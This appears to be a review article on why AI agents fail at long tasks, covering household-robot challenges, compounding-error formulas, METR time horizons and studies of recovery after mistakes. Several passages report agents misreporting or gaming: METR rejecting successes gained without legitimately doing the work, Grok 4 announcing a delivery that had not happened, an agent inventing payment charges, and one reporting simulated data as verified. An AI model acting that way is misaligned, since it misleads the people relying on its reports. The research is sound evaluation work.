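The rules were stricter in 2026, when a robot could take only one and a half times as long as the average human demonstration of the task, down from twice as long in 2025. The new tasks seem to have been slightly easier, at least for IF1001, the team of He and colleagues, which scored 0.639 on them and 0.588 on the old ones in its own tests. But 0.588 is still more than twice the winning score of 2025, so easier tasks explain little of the improvement.

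The Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge*, written by the 2025 winners, describes two difficulties that help explain the low scores. One is that different stages of a task often look alike. A robot that sees a closed shoebox can't tell from the image alone whether it has finished packing or not yet started. The other is that the 10,000 human demonstrations used for training were all successful, so a robot that learned from them had seen very few examples of what to do after dropping something.

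The same team finished ninth in 2026. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) report that a single failed grasp still ended many runs. Training a version of the model on examples of recovery raised its success rate at turning on a radio from about 50% to 60–75%. A similar attempt with a coffee-making task gave no statistically significant gain, and the team had no time to collect recovery examples for all 100 tasks.

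They had also concluded that the 2025 model needed more training. After much longer training and several other changes, its successor scored 0.371 on the original 50 tasks, up from 0.260. The gain was clear but much smaller than the leaders' gains.

Even the leading systems were inconsistent. He and colleagues took the best result that any version of their system had achieved in each test scene, across all their evaluations. Together, these results had a success rate of 79.5%, almost twice the 41.2% of their official entry. At least one version could therefore handle most of the scenes, but no single version could handle them all. Some of the difference is probably luck, because choosing the best of many attempts favours lucky runs.

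### A language model at the controls

Larchenko and colleagues' entry controlled movement with a vision-language-action (VLA) model that learned from demonstrations and received a code for each task instead of written instructions. On 14 tasks where this model did badly, they gave control to GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model. Astra first practised on training scenes and kept notes. During the test, it requested images and positions and set goals, such as where the gripper should go. Conventional software turned each goal into movements.

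Astra averaged 0.639 on these tasks, while the VLA averaged 0.108. This comparison favours Astra, because the team chose tasks where the VLA was weak, and often tasks where Astra had already done better. In a broader test cited by He and colleagues, Astra controlled the robot in all 100 tasks, with material prepared from demonstrations. It attempted each task once and completed 37%, close to the second-place entry, though one attempt per task gives only a rough estimate.

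Astra's results depended on the software that connected it to the robot. At first it estimated positions from the pixels of an image and missed objects by centimetres. The team then gave it positions calculated from the simulator's depth images, which were accurate to about a thousandth of a millimetre. Ordinary depth cameras are far less accurate, so Astra would probably miss more often in a real kitchen. Larchenko and colleagues thought that changes like this mattered more than the wording of the prompts.

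### A real robot in a real building

Sharrock and colleagues tested language models on a real robot in October 2025. The robot was small and wheeled, a little like a robot vacuum cleaner, and had no arms, so the models didn't have to handle objects. They had to deliver butter to someone, and the researchers tested both the whole delivery and parts of it separately. Six models tried each task five times. Three people controlled the same robot remotely with the same tools, without knowing the layout or the tasks beforehand.

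| Task | Average of six models | Best result by a model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a route in several short moves | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 27% | 40% | 100% |

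Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average, 40%, compared with 95% for people. With only five attempts per task, small differences between models mean little, but the gap between models and people is too large to be luck.

Most of the failures involved judging space or dealing with people. While trying to get a better view of the packages, Claude Opus 4.1 turned too far, lost track of its direction and gave up. Several models planned straight routes through walls. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and left for its charging dock six seconds later, before anyone could have taken it. Since the robot had no arms, these errors came from the part of the system that makes decisions, and better movement control would not have prevented them.

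The models in that test are now more than a year old, but *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five current Claude models in six everyday situations. When the researchers described a situation in text and asked what the model would do, the models nearly always behaved well. When the same models controlled a simulated robot, they often misunderstood what was around them. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these aren't rates to expect in a home. But the results show that a model's good answers about a situation are weak evidence of what it will do when controlling a robot.

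### Partial views, slipping objects, time and damage

Most of these results come from tests that remove some of the difficulties of having a body.

| Test | Where the agent acts | What the test makes easier |
|---|---|---|
| *SMH-Bench* | Simulated devices, without a body | Device states are exact, and valid commands always work |
| LongAct, by Zhu and colleagues | Simulated houses | Object outlines and distances are exact, and one command picks up an object |
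| BEHAVIOR Challenge | Simulated houses with detailed physics | Distances are exact, and the simulation can wait for the model |
| RoboBench, by Luo and colleagues | Nowhere; the model answers questions, mostly about real robots | The model moves nothing |
| Butter-Bench, by Sharrock and colleagues | A real building | The robot has no arms, and existing software handles mapping and obstacles |

A web agent can often read the text of a whole page, including the parts off screen, but a robot sees only what its cameras face, and its own arm can block the view. Images also can't show everything that matters. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, the robot had no sense of touch, so Astra had to judge from the images and the position of the gripper's fingers whether it was holding an object.

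Objects can also move by accident. A shoe can slip out of a gripper halfway across a room, whereas a ticked box on a web page normally stays ticked. A failed grasp may also move the shoe, so repeating the same movement will miss again. At first, Astra sent the robot short series of movements without feedback and then couldn't determine what had happened. Larchenko and colleagues replaced these series with single goals, using software that adjusted the robot's movement along the way and reported when the robot was stuck.

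Time is another limit. The simulation stopped whenever Astra was thinking, and a typical run took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the events in it. In a real kitchen, the food would have kept cooking while the model decided what to do. A faster model can respond in time, but it may reason less well. Sharrock and colleagues note that robotics companies choose language models much smaller than the best available ones, which makes their robots respond faster.

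Finally, a robot can damage itself and its surroundings. Astra's robot fell over during long drives until the team limited its speed to 20 centimetres per second. In Sharrock and colleagues' tests, models drove the real robot down stairs. They began to avoid stairs once the instructions mentioned that the robot had wheels, but they didn't always recognize stairs when they saw them. One model moved closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning to the researchers, and drove over the edge. Larchenko and colleagues could restore a simulated house in about ten seconds after a failed run, but a real robot that has fallen down stairs can't be reset that way.

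## Why do small errors grow with the length of a task?

An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any single step can still fail most of its long tasks, partly because every extra step is another chance to go wrong. In some tests, agents also make more errors per step as the task gets longer.

### The arithmetic of many steps

Suppose a task takes n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one error ruins the run. If the errors are independent of each other, then

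chance of success = p^n

With p = 0.99 and 100 steps, this gives

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

So an agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes only 37% of its tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

If an agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.99, its chance of finishing a task falls to one half (s = 0.5) at about n = 69 steps. This length is the agent's half-life. Each additional 69 steps halves the chance again, so the agent finishes a quarter of its 138-step tasks. If p rises to 0.999, the half-life rises to 693 steps. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of single steps can make progress look slower than it is, because a gain of less than one percentage point in per-step accuracy can allow tasks ten times as long.

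Agents can also repair some of their errors. If an agent makes an error on a share e of its steps and repairs a share r of those errors, then

chance of success = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

An agent that makes an error on 2% of its steps and repairs none of them finishes about 13% of its 100-step tasks (0.98^100). If it repairs 80% of its errors, only 0.4% of its steps have an unrepaired error, and it finishes about 67% of the tasks (0.996^100).

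| Steps that leave an error behind | Half-life | Success at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 steps | Less than 0.01% |
| 2% | 34 steps | 13% |
| 1% | 69 steps | 37% |
| 0.4% | 173 steps | 67% |
| 0.1% | 693 steps | 90% |

Most of the assumptions behind these numbers don't hold for real tasks. Some steps are harder than others, so one moving pop-up can stop an agent that has handled fifty ordinary pages. Some errors are also more serious than others. Fixing an error takes extra steps and may be impossible, as with the wrongly returned shoes.

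An agent's errors aren't independent, which can raise or lower its success rate. They tend to cluster in the tasks it finds hard, as they did in OSWorld 2.0, so more runs are free of errors than if errors were independent. But an error can also make the next one more likely, which makes recovery harder.

### When one error leads to others

Robotics researchers studied this problem before language-model agents existed. In imitation learning, a program copies an expert, such as a human driver, to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell considered a policy that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. If an error lets a car drift towards the edge of the road, the policy faces a situation that a careful driver never showed it, and its training gives no guarantee about what it will do there. In the worst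 case, it gets every remaining step wrong.

Over T steps, the chance that the first error comes at any particular step t is at most ε. That error can spoil step t and everything after it, which is T − t + 1 steps. Adding up all the possible positions gives

expected number of wrong steps ≤ ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

If a policy never recovers from an error, the upper bound on its expected number of wrong steps grows with the square of the task's length. (Ross and Bagnell's bound, εT², is larger because it also covers policies that make most of their errors early.) A policy that always recovers after one wrong step makes only about εT errors. With an error rate of ε = 0.01 and T = 100 steps, the expected number of wrong steps could be as high as 50.5 without recovery, compared with 1 with recovery.

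The bound is a worst case for a policy that has learned only from situations the expert encountered. A year later, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon showed that the growth can be close to linear if the policy practises, the expert supplies the right action for the situations it gets into, and its errors are recoverable. The household robots in the BEHAVIOR Challenge came close to the case the bound describes, because all their training demonstrations were successful. Language models fit that case less well because, although they learn mostly from text that other people wrote, many newer models also train on their own attempts, including the failed ones.

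### A model that sees its own errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether language models make more errors on a long task even when the task requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The words served as the plan and the dictionary supplied all the knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

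If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the correct running totals after these two words are 12 and 7. A model that writes 8 instead of 7 has made an error. If the next number is 10 and it writes 18, that turn counts as correct, because the model added properly to the total it had. This scoring method measures the accuracy of each turn separately from the accuracy of the whole task.

The main experiment used seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the smallest two got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain an error. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, so the simple formula with a fixed p didn't hold.

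The drop in accuracy had two likely causes. The text the model had to read was getting longer, and it contained more and more of the model's own errors. To separate these, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and chose how many were wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, which shows an effect of length. When they planted more errors in a history of the same length, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. They call this effect of errors self-conditioning. Their explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely.

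Larger models completed many more turns, and those with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when their history contained no errors. Their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors, so increasing model size did not eliminate self-conditioning in this test.

Reasoning before answering worked better. Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helped, because it rewards correct results rather than likely continuations. It may also have helped that the models' earlier reasoning was absent from the record and that they worked out each new turn without referring to their old answers. Reasoning also let models do more in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more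 than six numbers at once without it, while GPT-5 managed 2,176 with it, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. All these models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to the limits of current ones.

Telling the models to check their previous total at each turn helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks filled up their context windows, and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the checks themselves.

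Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped more. The Gemma3 model lasted longer, and it did best with the fewest turns. A short history works for a running sum because the last total contains everything the model needs. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found the opposite with nine older models on tasks such as updating several account balances or tracking a variable among distractions. Their success fell faster with task length when the history was shortened than when it was kept in full. The two results are compatible if shortening the history helps when it removes mainly errors and harms when it removes useful work, as with deleting old replies from conversations.

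Adding numbers is much simpler than running a web browser or a robot, so Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in more realistic tasks by reading descriptions of failed runs from three agent tests. They estimated that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of the failures in GAIA (general research questions), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks in text form). These estimates are judgements based on written descriptions, and an agent that repeats a bad search may have run out of ideas rather than been influenced by its errors. The planted errors are much stronger evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, but only for the simple addition task.

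### Making the same kinds of task longer

Wang and colleagues lengthened tasks in a benchmark called HORIZON, which covers websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. They collected more than 3,100 runs, mainly with GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. For the web and operating-system domains, they started with tasks GPT-5 mini could already do every time, so that later failures would be due to the added length.

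They made tasks longer in two ways. In operating-system and database tasks, they usually inserted extra steps, such as one or two permission checks or a few more filters. In web and robot tasks, they joined several independent tasks into one. For example, an agent in a combined web task might have to put a laundry detergent on a wish list and find the total of the latest cancelled order. In one such run, the agent added the detergent, found the total, and then started searching again for a detergent to add.

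In every domain, success held steady or fell gradually at first and then dropped sharply. The robot tasks had one of the steepest declines.

| Length of the robot task | GPT-5 models | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Second level | 40.7% | 25.9% |
| Third level | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Longest | 7.4% | 3.7% |

If each second-level task had been equivalent to two of the shortest tasks in a row, and errors had been independent, the GPT-5 models would have succeeded about 86% of the time (0.926 × 0.926). Their actual success rate was less than half of that, so something other than simple compounding must have made the longer tasks harder.

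One explanation is that the robot agent wrote its whole plan from the positions of three coloured cubes before the arms moved. The plan could use only four actions: return to the starting position, move a gripper to an exact place and angle, close it, and open it. If the first cube ended up slightly out of place, the rest of the plan still used the old positions. A web agent sees a new page after each action, but the robot agent had no chance to correct itself, so its repair rate was effectively zero.

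HORIZON doesn't separate the effect of planning without feedback from physical difficulties, such as objects that slip or fall over. It also doesn't clearly support Wang and colleagues' claim that web agents can stay reliable at step counts where robots fail, because web success also collapsed after only a few tasks were joined together. Each of those tasks contains several clicks, so adding one web task lengthens a run much more than adding one permission check. The number of added tasks is therefore a poor measure for comparing domains.

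Wang and colleagues also sorted the failures into seven categories, and a run could belong to several. They consider the last three categories in the table mainly problems of long tasks.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Something changes or fails, and the agent doesn't notice | A gripper drops a block and the agent carries on |
| Instruction | The request is unclear, or the agent follows only part of it | A robot puts a block in the matching bowl instead of the mismatching one |
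| False assumption | The agent treats a guess as a fact | An agent enters an invented name and email in a contact form |
| Planning error | The agent chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order | An agent deletes a backup before it has finished moving the data |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent ignores information that is still in its record | After filtering for new products, an agent adds a refurbished one to the cart |
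| History error accumulation | Later steps build on an earlier error | A table includes deleted records, and every later analysis uses it |
| Memory limitation | Information no longer fits in the record | An agent scrolls through a list and loses the figures from the top |

A language model assigned most of the labels. On a sample of 40 failed runs, it agreed well with one human annotator (kappa 0.84), while two human annotators agreed less with each other (0.61). Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. The evidence for memory is fairly weak, since forgetting, memory limits and false assumptions together made up only 27.5% of the failures. Their main breakdown also groups failures by domain rather than by length, so it doesn't directly show how failures change with length.

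Longer histories can reduce success even when the task stays the same. Albayaydh and colleagues cite research in which web agents completed 40–50% of tasks with a short history but under 10% of the same tasks with a longer one. Most of these agents lost track of the goal or repeated themselves, although the information they needed was still available.

### METR's time horizons

It is hard to compare a web purchase with a programming job by counting steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks the agent has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR runs agents on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm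 of the human time. The horizon measures human time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much sooner than a person would.

In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months. By October 2026, METR's data showed a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR had first reported 14.5 hours for that model. The data had no horizons for newer models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the best agents of late 2026 probably have horizons well above 12 hours.

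The recent figures are also less certain than the early ones. METR (2026) warned in March that its tasks were becoming too easy for the best models, which makes the results depend more on how analysts fit the curve. Correcting one error in the fitting method lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. According to Metavert, METR also rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the agents had passed without legitimately doing the work.

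### Does an agent have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's curves. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given that the run hasn't failed yet. If an agent has the same hazard for each minute that a human would need, its success rate falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

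chance of success = 0.5^(t / h)

Here t is the human time for the task and h is the 50% horizon, which becomes the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. This is the p^n formula with minutes in place of steps. Ord thought this pattern would suggest that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

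The formula predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 32% as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured figure was about 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The formula fit people less well. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them a 6% success rate at 12 hours. They completed more than 20%. People may be better at fixing their mistakes, or the result may come from combining people of different ability.

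Hamilton (2026) then fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change during a task. It has the form

chance of success = 0.5^((t / h)^k)

The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found values of k between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this result in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard.

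The choice of curve matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. The table compares the two curves for an agent with a 12-hour horizon.

| Prediction | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 80% success | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Longest task with 99% success | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Success on a 24-hour task | 25% | 35% |
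| Success on a 48-hour task | 6% | 20% |

Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well but give very different predictions for 99% success. A business that needs 99% reliability can't get a trustworthy figure by extending either curve.

### Easy tasks, hard tasks and hidden differences

A curve of success rate against task length, averaged over many tasks, doesn't show how the error rate changes within each task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with an error on 0.1% of steps, and half are hard, with an error on 1.9%. At 100 steps, it finishes 90% of the easy tasks and 15% of the hard ones, or 53% overall. At 200 steps, it finishes 82% and 2%, or 42% overall. A constant hazard would have brought the success rate down from 53% to 28%, so the agent seems to have become more reliable as it went on, even though its error rate never changed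 within any task. The success rate fell less because most of the successful long runs were on easy tasks.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any Weibull curve with k below 1 can come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard, or even from tasks whose hazards rise. Hamilton's result therefore doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

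Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open models on 396 tasks and concluded that long runs fail faster than a constant hazard predicts, with reliability falling more than proportionally as tasks become longer and more complex. Their scores don't support this if length means the time a task takes a human. On software tasks, the average partial score fell from 0.90 for tasks of up to five minutes to 0.44 for tasks of at least two hours, whereas under a constant hazard a 90% success rate at five minutes would fall to 0.9^24 ≈ 8% at two hours. The comparison is rough because partial scores fall more slowly than completion rates. On document-processing tasks, the partial score fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

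Mittal's tests give somewhat better evidence of a rising hazard. In one, an agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting each link to find the next. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time with four links, 67% of the time with eight and 27% with sixteen. If the hazard had stayed constant after eight links, the success rate with sixteen would have been 45%. The results are noisy, though, and a smaller Qwen model did better with sixteen links than with four. Across all the tests, a curve with constant per-step reliability fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

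Mittal also found that average step accuracy in long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. That average includes steps after the first error, when the agent may already be working from a wrong result, so the drop does not show that an agent that has made no errors so far becomes more likely to fail. Mittal's forecast of 24% success at 100 steps is also hard to accept, because it is supposed to follow from an average accuracy of 61% per step, and 0.61^100 is practically zero.

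### The same steps in a longer task

To avoid comparing easy tasks with hard ones, Zhao gave a model the same arithmetic problems at two lengths. At each step, the model multiplied the previous answer by one number and added another, taking both from lists in the prompt. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) of the short version and 573 of 800 runs (72%) of the long one.

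Three further experiments, including one with a different model, gpt-oss-20b, gave similar results. The longer lists in the prompt accounted for most of the effect in Qwen3-8B, even though they added only 144 tokens, and for about half of it in gpt-oss-20b. On at least some of the problems, both models also made errors more often in the second half of the long version than in the first. When Qwen3-8B received the second half as a new task with the correct starting value, its error rate fell back to about that of a short task. Splitting up a long task may therefore help if someone can check the result of each part before the next begins.

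The tests used arithmetic problems and two fairly small models, which wrote one long answer and took no actions. The results still show that p can depend on the length of the whole task, which the p^n formula and the half-life argument leave out.

Zhao also reanalysed METR's data, in which agents had tried most tasks several times. If tasks differ greatly in difficulty, repeated runs of the same task will tend to have the same outcome, so agreement between runs helps to separate differences between tasks from changes in the hazard during a task. Zhao found no evidence that the hazard falls during a task. For all five leading models in METR's older data, the analysis pointed to a rising hazard. Results from the newer data were less consistent, and none of the ten leading models clearly showed a rise when Zhao used only tasks for which METR had measured, rather than estimated, how long humans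 take.

Even the clearer results depend on the assumption that the beginning of a long task is as hard as a short task. The arithmetic experiments show that this can be false, and if it is false in the same way for METR's tasks, the hazard will seem to rise faster than it does. Testers can't tell from final results alone whether the assumption holds. Zhao recommends that they give tasks of different lengths the same beginning and record whether each run is still correct at fixed points.

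## What happens after an agent's first mistake?

In a September 2026 study, Rahman and colleagues looked for the first mistake in each of 2,518 agent runs and examined what followed it. The agents worked in a command-line terminal in 1,851 runs (TerminalBench), repaired faults in real software projects in 565 (SWE-bench), and analysed biological data in 102 (BixBench). Most of the agents used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers released 1,423 of the runs, with their labels, as a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

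### Labelling the runs

A step counted as a mistake if the agent committed to something rather than just reading a file, the decision was wrong on the evidence available at that point, and it led away from a solution. Two annotators independently looked for the first such step in each run. They agreed fairly well on whether there was one (kappa 0.77) and on where it was (0.73), and a third annotator settled disagreements. In the terminal and software runs, all the other steps also have labels, which the researchers took from existing datasets and checked.

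Each label concerns only the step itself, so the clicks after the wrong tick in the shoe example would count as correct.

| | Clear first mistake | No single first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 343 runs | about 804 runs |
| Task failed | about 783 runs | 588 runs |

Among the runs with a clear first mistake, 69.5% never recovered. In 38.5% the agent never noticed the mistake, and in 72.6% it carried on by issuing new commands or declaring the task done. All three happened in only 13.7%. Agents that noticed had usually just received an error message. Without an error message, agents noticed the mistake in only about one run in seven.

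The pooled recovery rate mostly describes terminal tasks, because nearly three quarters of the runs with a first mistake were terminal runs. Models were used to judge from an agent's written reasoning whether it had noticed its mistake, so an agent that corrected itself without comment would count as not having noticed. The recovery figures also leave out the 43% of failed runs in which the failure built up gradually, with no single first mistake.

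Of the failed terminal and software runs, 84.1% ended on a step that looked correct (a figure caption in the same study gives 83.5%). A high percentage is expected because most steps are correct. In the terminal runs, 87.6% of failures ended on a correct step, and about 89% of all steps were correct, so the last step of a failed run was about as likely to look right as any other. In the software runs, 70.7% of failures ended on a correct step. Someone who checked only the last step would therefore miss most failures of either kind.

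### Root faults and their consequences

Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted 6,967 mistakes into 78 types and marked each as either a new error or a consequence of an earlier one. Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Errors of reasoning and planning made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes. A run full of rejected commands may therefore have begun with a reasoning error, such as a wrong assumption about which programs were installed.

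The share of root faults fell from 58% in the first third of the runs to 39% in the last. A second model's labels agreed reasonably well on which mistakes were root faults (kappa 0.64) but poorly on the exact type (0.30), so the broad pattern is more reliable than the count for any single type.

### Why software agents recover more while noticing less

Software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes, yet they solved the task in 72% of the runs that contained one. Terminal agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved the task in only 19% of such runs. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A software project has tests, and when one fails, the agent can see that something is wrong and often which line of code the program stopped at. The agent can fix the failure without acknowledging that it caused the problem, and a passing test then confirms the repair.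 A terminal agent may realize that something has gone wrong but get no such help in finding the cause or confirming a fix.

Within each kind of task, noticing the mistake made almost no difference to whether agents recovered. In a separate comparison, software agents recovered in 76% of runs whether or not they had noticed, and terminal agents recovered in 18% of runs if they had noticed and 16% if they hadn't.

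Feedback is a plausible explanation, but the study didn't run the same tasks with and without tests. Mistakes in code may also be easier to undo, since an agent can usually edit a file again.

In *Failure as a Process*, a study of 1,794 terminal runs, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found visible error signals in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Where signals appeared, agents responded to at least one before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs but 37% of the failed ones. This can be consistent with the finding about noticing, because responding to an error means more than acknowledging it. The gap also partly reflects hindsight, since "too late" means after the point from which the agent never recovered. In the failed runs, that point came a median of one step after the decisive error, which left little time to respond.

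In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it, so errors alone don't distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

### How long a streak of mistakes lasts

Rahman and colleagues also measured how often one wrong step follows another. These rates describe a two-state chain, in which the run moves between "right" and "wrong" and the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. Let a be the chance of a wrong step after a right one, and b the chance of a wrong step after a wrong one. Then

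average streak of wrong steps = 1 / (1 − b)

long-run share of wrong steps = a / (a + 1 − b)

For the software runs, b = 0.404, so the average streak is 1 / 0.596 ≈ 1.7 steps.

| | Software | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a right step (a) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step (b) | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Average streak of wrong steps | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Streaks of five steps or more | 2.7% | 11.4% |
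| Share of wrong steps, calculated | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Share of wrong steps, measured | 4.3% | 10.9% |

A wrong step makes another wrong step more than ten times as likely, but the agent normally recovers within two or three steps. The average length of a streak of wrong steps is roughly the number of wrong steps divided by the number of streaks, so it doesn't depend on the chain being a good model, though the share of long streaks does.

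Four in five terminal runs with a mistake fail, and short streaks alone can't explain why. Half of the failed terminal runs in TRAVERSE had made their first mistake by about step 7, and half went on for at least 24 steps, most of them correct. Much of the lasting damage must therefore come from what the wrong steps leave behind, such as a deleted file, a wrong entry or a false belief in the agent's record.

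For example, in a run described by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a software repository. At step 2 it tried to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder, where even perfect pages would be useless. The first sign of the mistake came at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository and received the message "not a git repository".

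### Could harder tasks explain the pattern?

Hard tasks produce more mistakes, and this alone can make one mistake seem to cause the next. Suppose nine runs in ten are on easy tasks, where the agent gets 2% of its steps wrong, and one in ten is on a hard task, where it gets 60% wrong. All the runs are equally long, and within a run no mistake affects the next step. Across all the runs, the chance of a wrong step after a wrong one is

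(0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.6²) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.47

After a right step, the chance is only about 4.5%. The gap resembles the measured one, although in this example a wrong step never leads to other mistakes and only indicates that the task is hard.

The real runs differed a great deal, and 1,328 of the 2,416 terminal and software runs contained no wrong step. The study reports rates for each domain as a whole, not for repeated attempts at the same task, so it can't show how much of the pattern comes from task difficulty. The same problem weakens the argument about leftover damage, because an agent facing a task beyond its ability would probably fail even if someone undid its first mistake.

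Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show that pooling runs from different tasks can make a failure predictor look better than it is. An agent attempted two tasks from Django, a web software project, ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these two failure rates, and no information from the runs themselves, scores 0.90 across all twenty runs on a common measure of prediction, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Within either task it scores 0.5, because it gives every attempt the same rating. Real monitors that used the early part of a run scored only 0.50–0.55 within a task.

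The experiments with planted errors in running sums avoid this problem because the task stayed the same, but they involved no environment that an agent could damage. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for desktop work in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*. They collected 619 failed runs by six models, found the error that had caused each failure, and restored the computer to its state between 0 and 25 steps after that error. The same model then continued from that state three times, once without help, once with a warning that there had been an error, and once with the location of the error.

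The three strongest models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3) recovered from 18% of these states without help, 24% with the warning and 37% when told where the error was. The task and the state were identical each time, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gain, and part of the problem was that the agents didn't know where the error was. But most runs failed even when the agent knew, which suggests that the damage was hard to repair or the task was too hard to finish.

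In one failed run, an agent auditing subscriptions skipped seven real payment records and invented charges at step 14. Fifty steps later, the invented charges were in a saved memo and a draft post, so correcting the post alone would have left the memo wrong. When an error had spread from one program to another like this, unaided agents returned to the original program in only 33% of runs. Agents told where the error was returned in 93%, but only about one in ten of those runs succeeded.

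No model recovered unaided from an error made 25 steps earlier. Hu and colleagues suggest that a major reason is short visual memory, because the agents could see only their last 20 screenshots. For the strongest models, though, this result rests on very few runs. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered in two of 11 runs when the error was 20 steps back and in none of seven when it was 25 steps back.

### Evidence that agents had and didn't use

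Agents that share a task may fail to correct each other's mistakes, even when they have evidence of them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems in November 2026. In the larger of their two collections, the fault typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. The agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but continued. One agent, whose job was to check a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

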